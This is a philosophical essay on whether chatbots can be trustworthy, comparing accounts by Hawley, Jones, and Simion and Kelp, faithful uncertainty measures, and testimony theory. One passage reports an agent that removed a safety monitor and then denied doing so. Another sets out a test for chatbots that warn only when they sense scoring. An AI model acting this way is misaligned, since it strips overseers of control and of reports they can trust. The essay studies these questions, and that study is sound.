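Katherine Hawley, who bases trustworthiness on commitment rather than good will, also requires people to know their limits. According to Simion and Kelp's (2023) summary of her 2019 view in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which takes caution about making new ones and diligence in keeping existing ones. Trustworthy people do not commit to more than they are competent to do. The view makes no demands on their motives, so someone who keeps every promise out of vanity can be trustworthy.

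How much self-knowledge this requires depends on how much a person takes on. A translator who is offered ten jobs but can do only seven of them well will break three commitments by accepting them all. They could avoid breaking any by refusing every job, which requires no self-knowledge. They need to know which seven they can do well only if they want to accept as many as possible without letting anyone down. Hawley's condition therefore counts against overconfidence but not excessive caution. Jones's counts against both, because a translator who refuses every job is hiding abilities that other people could use.

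Hawley's view fits single answers better than Jones's does. If a chatbot were a person, saying "The deadline is 4 May" would make it responsible for the date being right, while saying "I think it's 4 May, but check the letter" would commit it to less. On this reading, a speaker who reports doubt commits only to what they can deliver. But a chatbot that hedged every answer would still count as trustworthy.

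Simion and Kelp object to this consequence. They describe a self-driving car that will not take on any commitments, including driving its owner to City Hall. It never breaks a commitment, yet it seems less trustworthy than a car that accepts trips and occasionally fails to complete them. A defender of Hawley could reply that the car is useless rather than untrustworthy, as we might say of a person who never promises anything. That reply is less convincing for a machine, because people build cars to drive and nobody would call a car that never moves trustworthy.

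### The fear case

Jones, unlike Hawley, cares why people do what we count on them to do. Someone who fears you may pay close attention to what you expect and do all of it. Jones argues that this person is keeping track of the threat of punishment, and that your expectations matter to them only as a guide to avoiding it. Jones then imagines an occasion when there is no prospect of punishment and the person believes there is none. They still fear you in general, but your counting on them no longer moves them, though it would still move a friend or a conscientious doctor.

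Self-interest fails in the same way. Jones takes an example from Russell Hardin, who took it from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A merchant called Trifonov and an army officer use army funds for their own profit. The arrangement works well until the officer's posting ends, when Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies the arrangement ever existed.

A developer might train a chatbot to admit doubt by giving it a higher score whenever it warns the user about an answer that turns out to be wrong. Because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, the chatbot learns to say "I'm not sure" about many of the answers it gets wrong. Is this chatbot like the frightened person?

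Rewarding a chatbot for giving warnings does not by itself make it like the frightened person. Parents praise children for owning up, and Jones thinks people become trustworthy through their early dealings with others. How a disposition arose is a separate question from what it responds to now. In ordinary use, a chatbot's answers usually earn no score, so removing the reward may change nothing. The chatbot resembles the frightened person only if it has learned to give warnings when there are signs that someone is scoring it.

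A test would therefore have to separate signs that the chatbot is being scored from signs that the user is depending on the answer. Researchers could ask the chatbot hard questions about medicines, many of which it gets wrong. In half the conversations, the prompt would suggest that an evaluator will score its expressions of doubt. Half the users in each group would say they are about to give the dose to a child, and the others would say they will look the answer up anyway. The researchers would then count how many of the wrong answers came with a warning. The table gives results for three imaginary chatbots.

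| Wrong answers with a warning | Scored, user depends on it | Scored, user will check | Not scored, user depends on it | Not scored, user will check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that tracks the score | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Chatbot that responds to the user | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Chatbot that warns from habit | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

All three look the same when the chatbot is scored and the user depends on the answer. Jones's variation matches the column where nobody scores the chatbot but the user still depends on it. In that column, the score-tracking chatbot gives no warning for 80% of its errors.

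The habitual chatbot passes this part of the test, although it isn't responding to anyone's dependence. It is like Kant, whose regular habits, Jones says, would express trustworthiness only if he learned that his neighbours relied on them and took their reliance as a reason to keep the habits up. For someone who just wants warnings, the habitual chatbot may even be the best of the three, since users who intend to check an answer sometimes forget.

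The researchers would also need to count warnings on right answers, because a chatbot can reach 70% by warning about nearly everything. If the chatbot gives its confidence as a number, the number should not depend on the stakes, since a dose is no more likely to be wrong because a child is going to take it. The stakes can reasonably affect whether the chatbot brings up its doubt without being asked.

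In a harder version of the test, the prompt would suggest that the evaluator prefers confident answers, while the user still needs to know about any doubt. That need is a compelling reason to give warnings and is not easily outweighed, so a chatbot that responds to it should mostly keep giving them. Trifonov failed a test of this kind once honesty was no longer rewarded.

Jones stipulates that the frightened person believes the threat has gone. Researchers can remove every mention of scoring from a prompt, but they cannot stipulate how the chatbot will interpret it. It may treat an apparently private conversation as another test. OpenAI has tried to address a related problem in the Model Spec, its published standard for how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even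 when a task shows signs of being an evaluation. If a model fully learned a rule like this and applied it to its warnings too, its suspicion that it was being tested would matter much less. Researchers would have to find out separately whether training achieves that.

Responsiveness can still be present when there is a reward. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, describes a trustworthy borrower who repays a loan under threat, so the repayment doesn't manifest the borrower's trustworthiness. A warning that a chatbot gives while being scored is uninformative for the same reason, so most of the evidence has to come from unscored conversations.

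### Whether a machine can be responsive

Even if a chatbot passed every version of this test, sceptics would deny that it takes the user's dependence as a reason. For Jones, taking something as a reason means using it to justify what one decides to do, and the sceptics think a machine does not decide anything in the required sense. A chatbot that warns the parent may have learned only that text about children and doses tends to be followed by a warning. We would not call a person responsive if they had the same habit of speech but did not care what happened to the child. Ryan argues that machines cannot be trusted because they have no feelings and cannot take blame, and those reasons lead to the same conclusion.

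Jones doesn't require trustworthy people to have friendly feelings or shared values, or, most of the time, to think about who is counting on them. But the other person's dependence must make a difference to what they do when something tempts them to ignore it. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning might include the sentence "The parent is going to act on this" and then give a warning. If researchers removed that sentence and the warning disappeared, the parent's dependence would be playing part of the role that a reason plays. A sceptic who thinks that having reasons takes understanding or concern could accept this result and still doubt that the chatbot has them. Behavioural tests are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

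Another reply to the sceptics is that machines do not need to be responsive. People can be competent and still not bother, so anyone who trusts a person needs some assurance about that person's will. A machine that cannot hold back its competence requires no such assurance, and demanding responsiveness from it would make it true by definition that only people can be trustworthy. This reply works well for pocket calculators, but less well for chatbots and the agents that developers build from the same models, which may be able to do something and still not do it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI had recently described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. If the agent had the information it needed to answer truthfully, it did not lack the competence to do so.

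The reply also doesn't address one of Jones's arguments. Jones rejects accounts on which anyone who gets the job done counts as trustworthy, whether they act from fear, habit, vanity or kindness. People with such different motives have nothing else in common, so calling them all trustworthy doesn't help us predict what they will do in other circumstances. Likewise, the three chatbots in the table behave identically when an evaluator is scoring them and a user also depends on them, but to predict what they will do the rest of the time, we need to know what triggers their warnings.

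### Trustworthiness as fulfilling a function

Simion and Kelp try to avoid these questions about psychology. They point out that a self-driving car can be more or less trustworthy even if it has no good will or character. On their account, trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. It comes in degrees, and the context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition has to be. A babysitter's obligations include watching and feeding the children, and someone who is hopeless with money can still be a trustworthy babysitter.

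A machine's obligations come from its functions, and Simion and Kelp distinguish two kinds. A design function is what the designer intends the machine to do. An etiological function is what earlier things of the same kind did that benefited people and helps explain why such things still exist. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. When the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

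Simion and Kelp's main example is a cancer-detection system whose designers left out the ability to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its designers intended. But such systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so this one is malfunctioning, and it is less trustworthy than a system that finds them. Simion and Kelp also use the example against attempts to extend Hawley's view to machines. If a machine's commitments come from its design, the defective system has not broken any. Appealing to further commitments that it inherits from being a cancer-detection system does not help, because the general kind has no design plan for those commitments to come from.

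Simion and Kelp do not discuss self-assessment, but their treatment of explainability suggests what they would say about it. On their account, a system that scores creditworthiness ought to be explainable because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know why. A complicated diagnostic system might not have to be, because patients would understand little of the explanation. By the same reasoning, a tool might not have to report its uncertainty if a specialist checks every output, but a chatbot probably would if its users act directly on its answers.

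Their remark about human speech would also give this obligation a firmer basis. They suggest that the practice of telling each other things survives because it gives hearers knowledge, so telling people something one does not know is a malfunction. If chatbots take part in that practice, they ought to mark the answers they don't know to be true. This requirement is case-level and doesn't depend on the chatbot caring about anyone.

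However, the etiological function of a chatbot is unclear. Chatbots may have spread because their answers are useful, or because they have a ready and pleasant answer to everything. If the second explanation is right, frequent admissions of doubt would interfere with that function. The developer's intention to build an honest chatbot would not change this, because etiological functions take priority over design functions. The account would then count a chatbot that bluffs as more trustworthy than one that admits its doubts.

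Other systems raise the same problem. The programs that choose what people see on social media exist because they hold attention and sell things, and they can do this well by encouraging habits that users regret. A credit-scoring model can be accurate overall but much less accurate for a small minority, and lenders may keep using it because its overall accuracy makes them money. Such systems fulfil their functions but are not worthy of their users' trust. Simion and Kelp could add fairness or users' welfare to the list of functions, but only where the designers intended it or the market rewarded it.

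One possible repair is to base a machine's obligations on its role in a human practice, and to ask what norms should govern that role given how people adapt to the machine. A diagnostic system that cannot explain itself may be acceptable as long as doctors still understand their patients' conditions well enough to explain them. Similarly, a system that reads scans need not flag its uncertain readings while radiologists look at every scan themselves, but it should do so once they look only at the scans it calls abnormal. These answers are sensible, but the approach requires a view about how medicine or lending ought to work, which the appeal to functions had seemed to make unnecessary.

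### Who makes the commitment

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave". One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model can only do this if it can assess itself. This raises the question of whether anyone has broken a commitment when a model tells a user that it is certain and turns out to be wrong.

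It would be odd to say that the model has made a commitment, because OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them without giving them the chance to agree or refuse. A model could be said to commit itself whenever it says "I'm certain", as a person would, but people who break commitments owe others an apology or compensation, and it is unclear how a model could owe anybody anything.

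The company is a better candidate. Jones allowed in 1996 that firms could have wills, and Alfano and Huijts apply Jones's account of trustworthiness to corporations. But a description of how a company wants its models to behave is not a promise that they will behave that way. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the *Model Spec* (2025) already said the same about the models then in use. At most, the company seems to have committed to working towards the standard. Developers who build on the models can also change most of the rules, which Constantin describes as defaults, so people using another company's app cannot assume that every rule applies.

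On Hawley's view, this caution counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company is not promising more than it can deliver. It also means that a user who acts on a confident wrong answer cannot complain that OpenAI broke a promise.

When the company admits that its models fall short of the Spec, it is reporting doubt about its own products. By Jones's standard the report is not very good, because it does not tell users where the models fall short. It also lacks a number, which even Adviser A gives. A richly trustworthy developer would signal the domains in which people can count on its models' expressions of uncertainty. It might say, for example, that the models' warnings catch most errors about drug doses but that nobody has tested them on legal deadlines. Alfano and Huijts suggest that institutions can also signal their trustworthiness by having someone the public already trusts vouch for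 them. A developer could ask an independent laboratory to measure how often the warnings are right.

Simion and Kelp's account does not require anyone to have made a promise. The Spec is good evidence of what the designers intend, so truthfulness about uncertainty is one of the model's design functions, and a model that bluffs is malfunctioning. The model therefore has an obligation, but people remain responsible when things go wrong. However, a developer could keep its model from having this obligation by never intending it to be truthful about uncertainty, unless the obligation also came from the history of chatbots.

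### Jones's account without responsiveness

Part of Jones's account applies to machines even if the sceptics are right that no machine can treat someone's dependence on it as a reason to act. A system can still be competent in some domains, have accurate information about which ones, and share that information with users. The argument for signalling also applies, because people choosing between chatbots are in much the same position as the villagers choosing between electricians. Dorsch and Deroy ask for something similar but call it reliability, so the disagreement is largely about terminology.

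Giving up responsiveness has a practical drawback. A conscientious doctor who moves to a new hospital will find some way to tell patients when a diagnosis is shaky, even if the forms have no box for it. We can expect this because we know what the doctor is responding to. Without a similar explanation for a machine's warnings, we have to test them again whenever the circumstances change. Even someone who thinks machines could never be responsive therefore has a reason to run the test with the reward absent, since it would reveal a chatbot whose warnings become rare when nobody is scoring it.

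There is also less reason to insist that the signals come from the machine itself. Jones allows certification boards to signal what people are competent to do, and a manufacturer can print a thermometer's range and margin of error on the box. A tool with one job may need no other signalling. But no label could cover everything people ask a chatbot, so a chatbot's self-assessment is much harder to replace. The user needs a warning about a particular answer, and Jones's definition of rich trustworthiness does not require one.

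## The view that expressed doubt should match the model's internal uncertainty

Yona and colleagues want chatbots to give warnings about particular answers, based on the model's own uncertainty rather than on whether the answer is correct. A chatbot should sound unsure if it would probably give a conflicting answer the next time someone asked, and it can sound confident if it would repeat itself. They call this faithful uncertainty, and they think developers can achieve it even if no model ever learns to separate all its right answers from its wrong ones.

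### Hallucinations as confident errors

People often call any false statement from a language model a hallucination. By that definition, a developer who wants no hallucinations has to make the model refuse whenever it might be wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. Withholding them all prevents 40 errors but also loses 60 right answers, and the developer can't use the model's confidence to withhold only the errors because it is the same for every answer. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and say that companies are often unwilling to accept it, so their models answer anyway.

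On this view, an error counts as a hallucination only if the model states it confidently. The model can then give all 100 answers and mark them as uncertain, much as a good doctor separates a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

The new definition doesn't remove any errors. Someone who can't check the 100 answers still has 40 wrong ones and doesn't know which they are. It helps by separating these answers from those the model gives with 95% confidence, so that people who can check know where to start.

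Many researchers seem to accept the distinction in principle. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. But when they surveyed 24 of the first authors, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty. Four said they had done so in their own work.

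### Measuring the match

The measure comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). Suppose a model says that Barack Obama was born in 1961. The researchers ask it the same question 20 more times, and a second model checks whether each new answer contradicts the first. "1962" would contradict it, but "August 4, 1961" would not. The model's intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict the original, so if 5 of the 20 do, it is 0.75.

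The judge also scores how decisive the original wording is, as the probability a reader would give the claim based only on that wording. "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores lower than "He was born in 1961." Both steps matched human judgment reasonably well. The decisiveness scores for common hedging phrases broadly agreed with a survey of the probabilities people attach to them. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on the judge's contradiction checks had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

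For a single claim, the faithfulness score is then:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If a model's intrinsic confidence is 0.75, a flat statement, which has a decisiveness of 1, scores 0.75. A hedge that readers take to mean 75% scores 1, and one that they take to mean 30% scores 0.55, so the measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little. A longer response gets the average score of its claims. Each answer has its own faithfulness score, whereas calibration is a property of many answers taken together. Adviser A, who says "80% sure" every time, would score badly on faithfulness unless all its answers were equally stable.

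### Why the goal might be feasible

To be faithful, a model's output only has to match its internal confidence, whereas eliminating errors requires the output to match the world. Yona and colleagues argue that a model with an internal confidence of 0.6 needs to detect that value and choose words that convey it. Whether 60% of such answers are true is a separate question. They conclude that better training could in principle teach models to do this, although current models do it poorly.

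The most persuasive part of this argument is that developers can calculate the target without an answer key. Training a model to be right about obscure facts requires someone to look them up, but developers can train it to express its uncertainty faithfully by using its own repeated answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges to a model's sampled answers and trained the model on them. It learned to hedge more faithfully without changing its underlying distribution of answers.

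In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models attach a confidence score to each sentence, and rewarded scores that matched how consistently the model made the same claim across samples. The model also had to predict what share of its scores would match. If a response's scores matched better than average, an accurate prediction gave the response extra weight in training. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the improvement carried over to other tasks even though the training used a single dataset.

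These results are encouraging, but a system can't necessarily report its own internal quantities. Blood pressure is internal to the body, yet most people need a cuff to measure it. A trained model might also learn a shortcut, as Yona and colleagues point out, such as hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure. That would score well as long as those were also the questions on which its answers varied.

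There may also be no single quantity to report. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three ways of estimating intrinsic confidence to seven models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models' measured faithfulness differed between estimators, even on identical pieces of reasoning. If no single signal exists, researchers partly decide the target by choosing an estimator. A developer could still settle on repeated sampling and tell users that "I'm confident" means "I would say this again", which is clear but may not be what users want to know.

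### A consistent error

Suppose a user asks when a local bridge opened. In ten samples, the model says 1931 nine times and 1934 once, and the right answer is 1934. The model's intrinsic confidence in 1931 is 0.9. If it says "I'm confident it was 1931" and readers take this to mean 90%, its faithfulness is a perfect 1, but the user is left with the wrong date. A hedge that readers took to mean 50% would score 0.6. A strong warning that they took to mean 10% would help the user most but score 0.2.

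One case like this doesn't refute the view, because even a perfectly calibrated adviser is wrong about a tenth of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. It matters how often this happens. Suppose there are 100 questions on which the model gives the same answer nine times in ten. If it is right about 90 of them, "I'm confident" is a good guide. If it is right about only 60, perhaps because its training data repeats a common mistake, the phrase misleads the user 40 times, yet the faithfulness score is the same in both cases.

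The score can't capture the difference because it compares decisiveness, the probability a reader gives to the claim being true, with intrinsic confidence, which is how rarely the model contradicts itself. Yona and colleagues say that "I am confident" should mean that the model would likely give the same answer again. Users could perhaps learn to read it that way, but decisiveness is scored as if they read it as a statement about the bridge.

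### Sincerity and accuracy

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Bernard Williams (2002) names two basic virtues of truth. Accuracy means that "you do the best you can to acquire true beliefs", and sincerity means that "what you say reveals what you believe". The definition of sincerity refers only to the speaker's beliefs, while the definition of accuracy must also refer to the truth. People who rely on what others tell them need those speakers to be both accurate and sincere.

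Faithful uncertainty is a machine version of sincerity. It is defined by how the model's words relate to its other answers, regardless of whether those answers are right. The comparison leaves open whether a model has beliefs. It is also imperfect because Williams thinks of sincerity and accuracy as more than reliable dispositions, since people have motives to conceal things and wishes that distort their judgment. Second-order reliability involves both judging and reporting, and faithfulness secures only the reporting, so a model can report a bad judgment perfectly, as in the bridge example.

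A source can be perfectly faithful with no discrimination at all. If Adviser C's answers never varied, its intrinsic confidence would always be 1, and by this standard it should flag nothing. Yona, Aharoni and Geva partly guard against this by averaging faithfulness across levels of intrinsic confidence, which exposes a model that sounds sure of everything, but only if some of its answers vary. A developer could therefore make confident wording more faithful by training the model to repeat itself. Yona and colleagues note a similar danger, that the training that makes models safe and helpful also tends to make them overconfident, and they list preserving the original uncertainty as an open problem.

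Liu and colleagues reward the model for correct answers and calibration against the facts as well as for faithfulness, because earlier work had found a trade-off between matching a model's internal confidence and matching its actual accuracy.

Sincerity may itself require more than faithfulness. In one of Williams's examples, a woman who has been opening your mail tells you, "Someone has been opening your mail," and you naturally conclude that it wasn't her. She hasn't lied, but you may not want to trust her again, because people rely on more than the literal content of what others say. A user who hears "I'm confident" will likewise conclude that the date is probably right. The model in the bridge example isn't concealing anything. But a developer who knew that its model's consistent answers in some field were often wrong, and still let it say "I'm confident" there, would be behaving rather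 like the woman.

### Honest mistakes

Yona and colleagues accept that faithfulness won't catch answers like 1931. They call these "honest mistakes" and say that developers can address them only by giving models more knowledge. They see that work as complementary to faithfulness, which shows users where a model's knowledge runs out. They give the same reply to the worry that work on uncertainty will distract from work on factual accuracy. Companies already have strong incentives to make their models more knowledgeable.

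"Honest" is a fair description if it means sincere, but calling a person's mistake honest usually also implies that they took reasonable care. A reviewer of *Truth and Truthfulness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines someone who shouts that a bear is coming whenever an enemy approaches in a bear suit. That person is wrong despite being sincere and careful. A model's mistake is less excusable if it could have looked up the bridge and didn't.

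More knowledge may also help less than expected. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. They compared nine models from two families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Larger models generally know more, so some of the consistent errors may come from false information the models learned rather than from gaps in their knowledge. However, all nine models are now well behind the best ones, and targeted corrections might reduce these errors even though increasing size did not.

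Kim and colleagues tested whether wrong answers persist when the question is rephrased or the instructions or sampling settings change. For 62% of the errors in the two small models they studied, at least one variation produced the right answer. The models already had the knowledge in these cases, as may be true in the bridge example, where one sample in ten gives 1934. But for the median question of this kind, only 17% of rephrasings worked in one model and 13% in the other. Errors that persisted through every variation were much harder to correct, and methods that supplied outside facts fixed only about 20% of those they detected.

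The same experiments suggest that models are less confident in many of their stubborn errors than they appear. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that the models never corrected or doubted fell from 36% to 4%. The models admitted doubt at least once about most of the others. But the detection methods based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

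### When an agent should search

Yona and colleagues extend their argument to agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines to carry out tasks. They argue that an agent still needs to know what it doesn't know. Tools let it look up facts it hasn't stored, but it has to decide when to search, when to stop, and what to do if a web page contradicts the answer it would have given. If it can't gauge its own uncertainty, the software around it has to make these decisions by crude rules, such as searching whenever a question is of a certain type. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that current agents search far more than they need to. Tests that grade only the final answer don't measure this, because an agent can get full marks while searching for things it already knew.

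This is a good argument that agents need to assess themselves, but it supports accuracy more than sincerity. An agent working alone has to act on its doubt but doesn't have to express it, so it needs a signal that tracks its errors. Suppose a wrong answer loses 5 points and a search loses 1. An agent that is 90% confident expects to lose 0.5 points by not searching, so it doesn't search. But if answers that it repeats nine times in ten are right only 60% of the time, the expected loss is 2 points, and it should have searched. The agent in the bridge example would make this mistake, and if it came across a page giving the right date, it might well prefer its own date.

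Williams counts such decisions as part of accuracy, which includes weighing the value of a piece of information against the cost of getting it.

### Decisive answers and better probes

A company might object that users like decisive answers and see hedging as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative work. In a longer text, the model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain and leave the rest unhedged. This answers the complaint that hedges get in the way, but it doesn't show that users would choose a chatbot that flags the date over a rival that just states it.

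Another objection is that the model may contain the truth even when its answers don't show it. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. If better probes did this reliably, there would be less reason to settle for faithfulness. Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile but doubt that models represent the truth uniformly across every obscure fact. Existing probes often fail on new kinds of question, and training models to confess hasn't carried over to factual errors, whereas confidence signals are already available.

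The evidence on consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked the same question again, partly supports both sides. Tan and colleagues tried to separate these errors from right answers on science questions. For one Llama model, a method based on how much the sampled answers varied had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. A probe of the model's internal activity reached 0.79, compared with 0.92 on errors that varied. The internal activity therefore contained useful information about consistent errors, which a report based on sampling alone would have left out.

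Adding a probe of a second model that read the first model's answer raised the figure to 0.87. Different models tend to make different consistent errors. One Qwen model gave the same wrong answer every time to some questions, and a larger Llama model did so on only 9.6% of them. The best warning about the bridge might therefore come from another model, and matching expressed doubt to internal uncertainty does not require a model to pass that warning on.

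## Whether a model's report of doubt counts as testimony

A chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1931 and adds, "I'm not sure about the date." We would normally believe a witness in court who said this, because people tend to know how well they remember something and have little to gain from pretending to be unsure. A fuel warning light has no memories and nothing to gain, but we believe it because somebody connected it to a sensor in the tank and it has come on before when the tank was nearly empty.

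A user may be entitled to take a chatbot's word without knowing its record if the chatbot is like the witness, but if it is like the warning light, somebody needs to have checked it. Philosophers discuss the first possibility as a form of testimony, which covers everything we learn by being told, not just what we hear in court.

Most of the risk comes from believing a chatbot when it expresses no doubt. Someone who wrongly believes "I'm not sure" usually wastes only the time it takes to check. But Adviser B flagged 25 answers out of 100, so anyone who checked only those was trusting the other 75 because B hadn't flagged them.

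### Why we may believe what people tell us

Reductionists think hearers need positive reasons to believe a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately depend on testimony. Otherwise, they say, we could justifiably believe any random blogger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes global and local versions of this view. Global reductionists require evidence that people generally tell the truth. Such evidence is hard to get because we mostly check what one person says against what others say. The global version also lumps together people's reports about their taste in music and their reports about quantum mechanics. Local reductionists require evidence that this speaker is reliable on this kind of subject, on this occasion.

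A local reductionist would want evidence about this chatbot's reports of doubt on this kind of question, not just evidence of its accuracy. A user could look up fifty dates the chatbot gave, some flagged as doubtful and some not, and compare the error rates. Few people will do this, and those who read a published test instead are relying on the testers' testimony, as they do when they buy a thermometer.

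Anti-reductionists think we may believe what we are told unless we have a reason not to, which philosophers call a defeater. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Thomas Reid, an early defender of the view, thought that human beings are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe each other, and have some sense of when not to. Critics reply with a case from Jennifer Lackey in which some aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten their friends. They argue that believing the report would be irrational, even though you have no particular reason to doubt it.

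Reid's argument does not extend to chatbots, because their dispositions come from training. Anti-reductionists could find another basis for believing chatbots by default, but many users already have a reason not to, because they know that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods confidently.

A report of doubt is also a defeater for the answer it accompanies. A user who was entitled to believe the date may lose that entitlement when the chatbot says it isn't sure. Anti-reductionism therefore makes accepting a chatbot's doubt easy to justify. But the view has an awkward consequence when a chatbot never hedges, because a trusting user would never receive this kind of defeater.

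In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that hedges can also fit an anti-reductionist theory based on social norms. A flat statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true. Without hedges, people who didn't know something would have to keep quiet or mislead their hearers. "I think" and "probably" let them share what information they have and warn the hearer that it may be wrong. The norm is that speakers should use a sentence only if they are in the position it signals, so someone who says "I guess it was 1931" must really be guessing that. The hearer is then justified in taking, at most, the position the speaker signalled. This works because people mostly follow the norm, partly from habit and partly because others blame those who break it.

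Chatbots learned to hedge from people who were subject to this norm, but nobody can shame a chatbot into following it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". On this account, those artifacts give us reason to believe a model only if training preserves the correction that kept people's testimony responsive to the facts. For example, people may have written "I think" when their evidence was weak, but a model could learn to use it just to be polite.

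On the assurance view, telling someone something means inviting them to trust you and vouching for its truth. The hearer's justification comes at least partly from this assurance, which defenders of the view do not count as evidence. An assurance has to be given intentionally, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if it was left by accident. Someone who says "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure" vouches for less than someone who just gives the date. A chatbot's report of doubt could justify belief in this way only if the chatbot, or someone responsible for it, were vouching for something.

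The main objection concerns an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend has assured only you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems just as well justified as yours. Perhaps chatbot users are always in Evelyn's position. Nobody has assured them of anything, but the chatbot's words may still be a good guide to the facts.

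### Instruments, speakers and technology

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes testimony-based belief, which relies on what another speaker says, from instrument-based belief, which relies on an instrument's output. Goldberg argues that only agents capable of knowledge are open to full normative assessment. We can criticise a person for claiming more than they knew, but not a faulty gauge, which we can only repair or replace.

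Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that the beliefs people get from chatbots are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. Theories of instruments were made for things like fuel gauges and barely cover statements in ordinary language. Theories of testimony assume a human speaker who means to tell us something, answers for its truth and can be trusted. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, classes automated train announcements as fake testimony because they sound like a person making statements when no person is. Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a non-human source in natural language.

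Suppose one program displays "60%" next to an answer and another writes "I'm about 60% sure." The first looks like an instrument, while the second seems to belong in Freiman's new category. But if both programs get the number from the same calculation, it is equally accurate in both, and users need the same evidence before relying on it, even though the wording might affect how they react.

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, notes that Freiman does not say when technology-based beliefs are justified. Iizuka suggests classifying these beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user who takes it at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, while a user who interprets it treats the chatbot as an instrument. For example, Iizuka keeps a clock at home that is always ten minutes fast, but can work out the right time from it because the error is stable.

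In the same way, if a chatbot's "I'm almost certain" is right 60% of the time, a user who knows this can read the phrase as "60%". Treating a friend like this might be insulting, but Iizuka sees no such problem with today's chatbots, and their many users can tell each other about the quirks they find. This works only if the quirks last, and Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that developers may adjust a chatbot between conversations. An update that made "I'm almost certain" more accurate would mislead users who had learned to discount it, until they noticed the change.

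### Whether anyone stands behind the words

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, objects to people publishing a model's text as though they had written it. Readers want writers to stake some reputation on what they say and to answer questions about it. According to the essay, a sentence written by a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and nobody stakes a reputation on it or answers questions about it.

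When a colleague says "I'm not sure", we can ask which part they doubt, and we remember whether their doubts are usually justified. People can keep a similar record for each version of a model, and a user can ask a chatbot which part of its answer it doubts. That reply, like the first expression of doubt, is useful only if it tracks the model's errors. But unlike a colleague, who loses some of their reputation by failing to warn us, the chatbot doesn't lose anything if it fails to warn the user.

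However, a company might lose something when its chatbot makes false claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations by the chatbot on its website, rejecting the defence that the chatbot was a third party. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, according to Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, though the ruling is subject to appeal. English claimants also have to pursue a company or an operator because AI systems are not legal persons, as New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) explains.

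These cases fit the idea that a chatbot can speak on somebody's behalf, and Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss using AI systems to make such "proxy assertions" for people. But *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people make commitments to each other when they speak, and that chatbots leave a gap where those commitments would be. A court can order a company to pay for a false statement even if nobody at the company vouched to this user for the date of this bridge.

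A company that is liable for its chatbot's confident errors has a reason to make the chatbot's warnings more accurate, but it could also protect itself by attaching a warning to every answer. Van Elswyk argues that speakers who hedge strategically deprive their hearers of justification for stronger beliefs. A chatbot that hedged every answer would do this to its users even when the answer was right.

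### The case for machine testimony

Some philosophers think machines can testify in the ordinary sense. Christopher Green argues that we don't need a separate category for beliefs a hearer gets from a machine if they have the same content and standing as beliefs from a person, and the hearer forms them using the same abilities and with the same experience. Freiman replies that this would blur the line between humans and machines by treating machines as things that have intentions and can be trusted.

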